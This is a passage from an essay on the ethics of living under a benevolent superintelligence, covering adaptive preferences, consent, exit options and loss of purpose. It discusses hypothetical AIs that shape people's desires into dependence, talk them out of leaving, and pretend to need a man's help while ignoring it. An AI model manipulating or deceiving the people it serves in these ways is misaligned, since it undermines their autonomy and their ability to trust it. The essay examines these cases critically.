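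Elster noted that adaptive preferences tend to change back when people get more options. If someone brings the fox a ladder and it still ignores the grapes, it may really dislike them. People who have lived both with and without the AI's care would therefore be better judges than people who have known only one. Even their judgement would be suspect if the AI had influenced them while they formed it.

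There is also a moral objection to shaping people's wants, apart from what it does to the evidence. In *Against Willing Servitude*, the philosopher Adam Bales considers the opposite case, in which people create AI systems that want to serve them. He argues that if AIs come to matter morally, shaping their desires this way would impair their autonomy, even though they would serve willingly. If that is right, an AI that made people into willing dependants would presumably wrong them too.

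### What could count as consent

People might consent before the AI can shape what they want. Simpson retells a small-scale example of this from Pettit. A man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise not to return it until 24 hours after he asks. When she makes him wait, she interferes with his choice, but on his terms, so she does not dominate him.

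The arrangement works because he gets the key back the next day. If she could keep it for ever, or if she spent those 24 hours persuading him that he no longer wanted it, he would no longer control her power over him. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person should not be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all his future freedom. The same objection applies to an irreversible agreement to let a superintelligence rule.

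Dependence on a benevolent AI would also bind people who never agreed to it. If 60% of voters chose Goertzel's AI nanny, the other 40% would have to live under it too. Over 200 years, about seven generations would be born under its care and influenced by it from childhood.

An option to leave would let each generation decide for itself whether to depend on the AI, but only if people could leave in practice. In 1748, the philosopher David Hume mocked the idea that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and has no savings consents to his government by staying in the country. Hume wrote that we might as well say a man carried aboard a ship while asleep consents to the captain's authority, because he is free to jump into the sea.

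The Amish, a Christian group in North America who avoid much modern technology, come closer to offering a real choice. Young adults raised Amish decide whether to be baptised into the church, and more than four in five join. That is some evidence that they value Amish life. But most left school at about 14, and leaving means moving away from nearly everyone they know, so some may stay because they have no good alternative.

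To leave a superintelligence's care, people would need somewhere to live that it did not run, and enough skill to run the place themselves. They would also need to be free to take their families, and the AI would have to not talk them out of leaving. Each region could spend one year per decade without the system's advice, then vote on whether to have it back. The vote would be better evidence than a survey of people still in its care, though a single year would probably make independence look worse than it is, because people would still be relearning how to manage.

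Neither kind of consent would fully satisfy Sparrow. A superintelligence that let people leave could still decide to bring them back. He allows that people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, but he thinks they should see this as a threat and not a promise. Consent would make the arrangement much less objectionable, even if it did not make people free in Pettit's sense.

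### Living without being needed

Besides the risks that AI will kill everyone or make them suffer terribly, Yampolskiy describes an "ikigai risk", named after a Japanese word for what makes life worth living. Even a benevolent AI could pose this risk. If machines are more creative than people and do every job better, people may find that they have nothing to contribute and see no purpose in their lives, even if they are safe and well fed.

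Bostrom takes this worry seriously and thinks it goes beyond jobs. People who lost their jobs could still raise children, learn languages and keep fit. But sufficiently advanced technology might make much of this unnecessary too, which Bostrom calls "deep redundancy". A pill could keep them fit, a machine could give them a new language overnight, and a robot might be better at looking after their children.

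He answers that people whom nobody needs could still have intense pleasure and rich experiences of beauty and understanding. He adds that they could do things for their own sake or adopt artificial purposes. A golfer, for example, tries to get a ball into a hole with a club, although carrying it there would be easier. Her goal is arbitrary, but once she has adopted it, she has to use her own skill to achieve it.

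People's ties to each other could also give them purposes that no machine could take over. If a mother wants her son to visit, a robot that is better at conversation is no substitute. A family that wants to keep up a tradition has to do so itself. This is Bostrom's most convincing answer, because people would still need one another even if they weren't needed for anything else.

There is some evidence on both sides. Chess is still popular decades after computers surpassed the best players, so people can care about an activity that a machine does better. But when the main factory in Marienthal, an Austrian village, closed around 1930, researchers led by Marie Jahoda and Paul Lazarsfeld found that people with far more free time did less with it. They borrowed about half as many library books, even though the library had stopped charging for loans. The villagers had also become very poor, however,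 which people under a benevolent AI would not be. Swedes who won large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives a decade later. But most winners keep working, so this does not show how people would cope if nobody needed their work.

A benevolent AI might try to make people feel needed when they were not. It could ask a man to help plan a bus route that it had already planned, thank him warmly and ignore his suggestions. He might enjoy the work as much as if his help were needed, as long as he never found out. To give him a real purpose, the AI would have to use his route, even if its own would have got people to work five minutes sooner.
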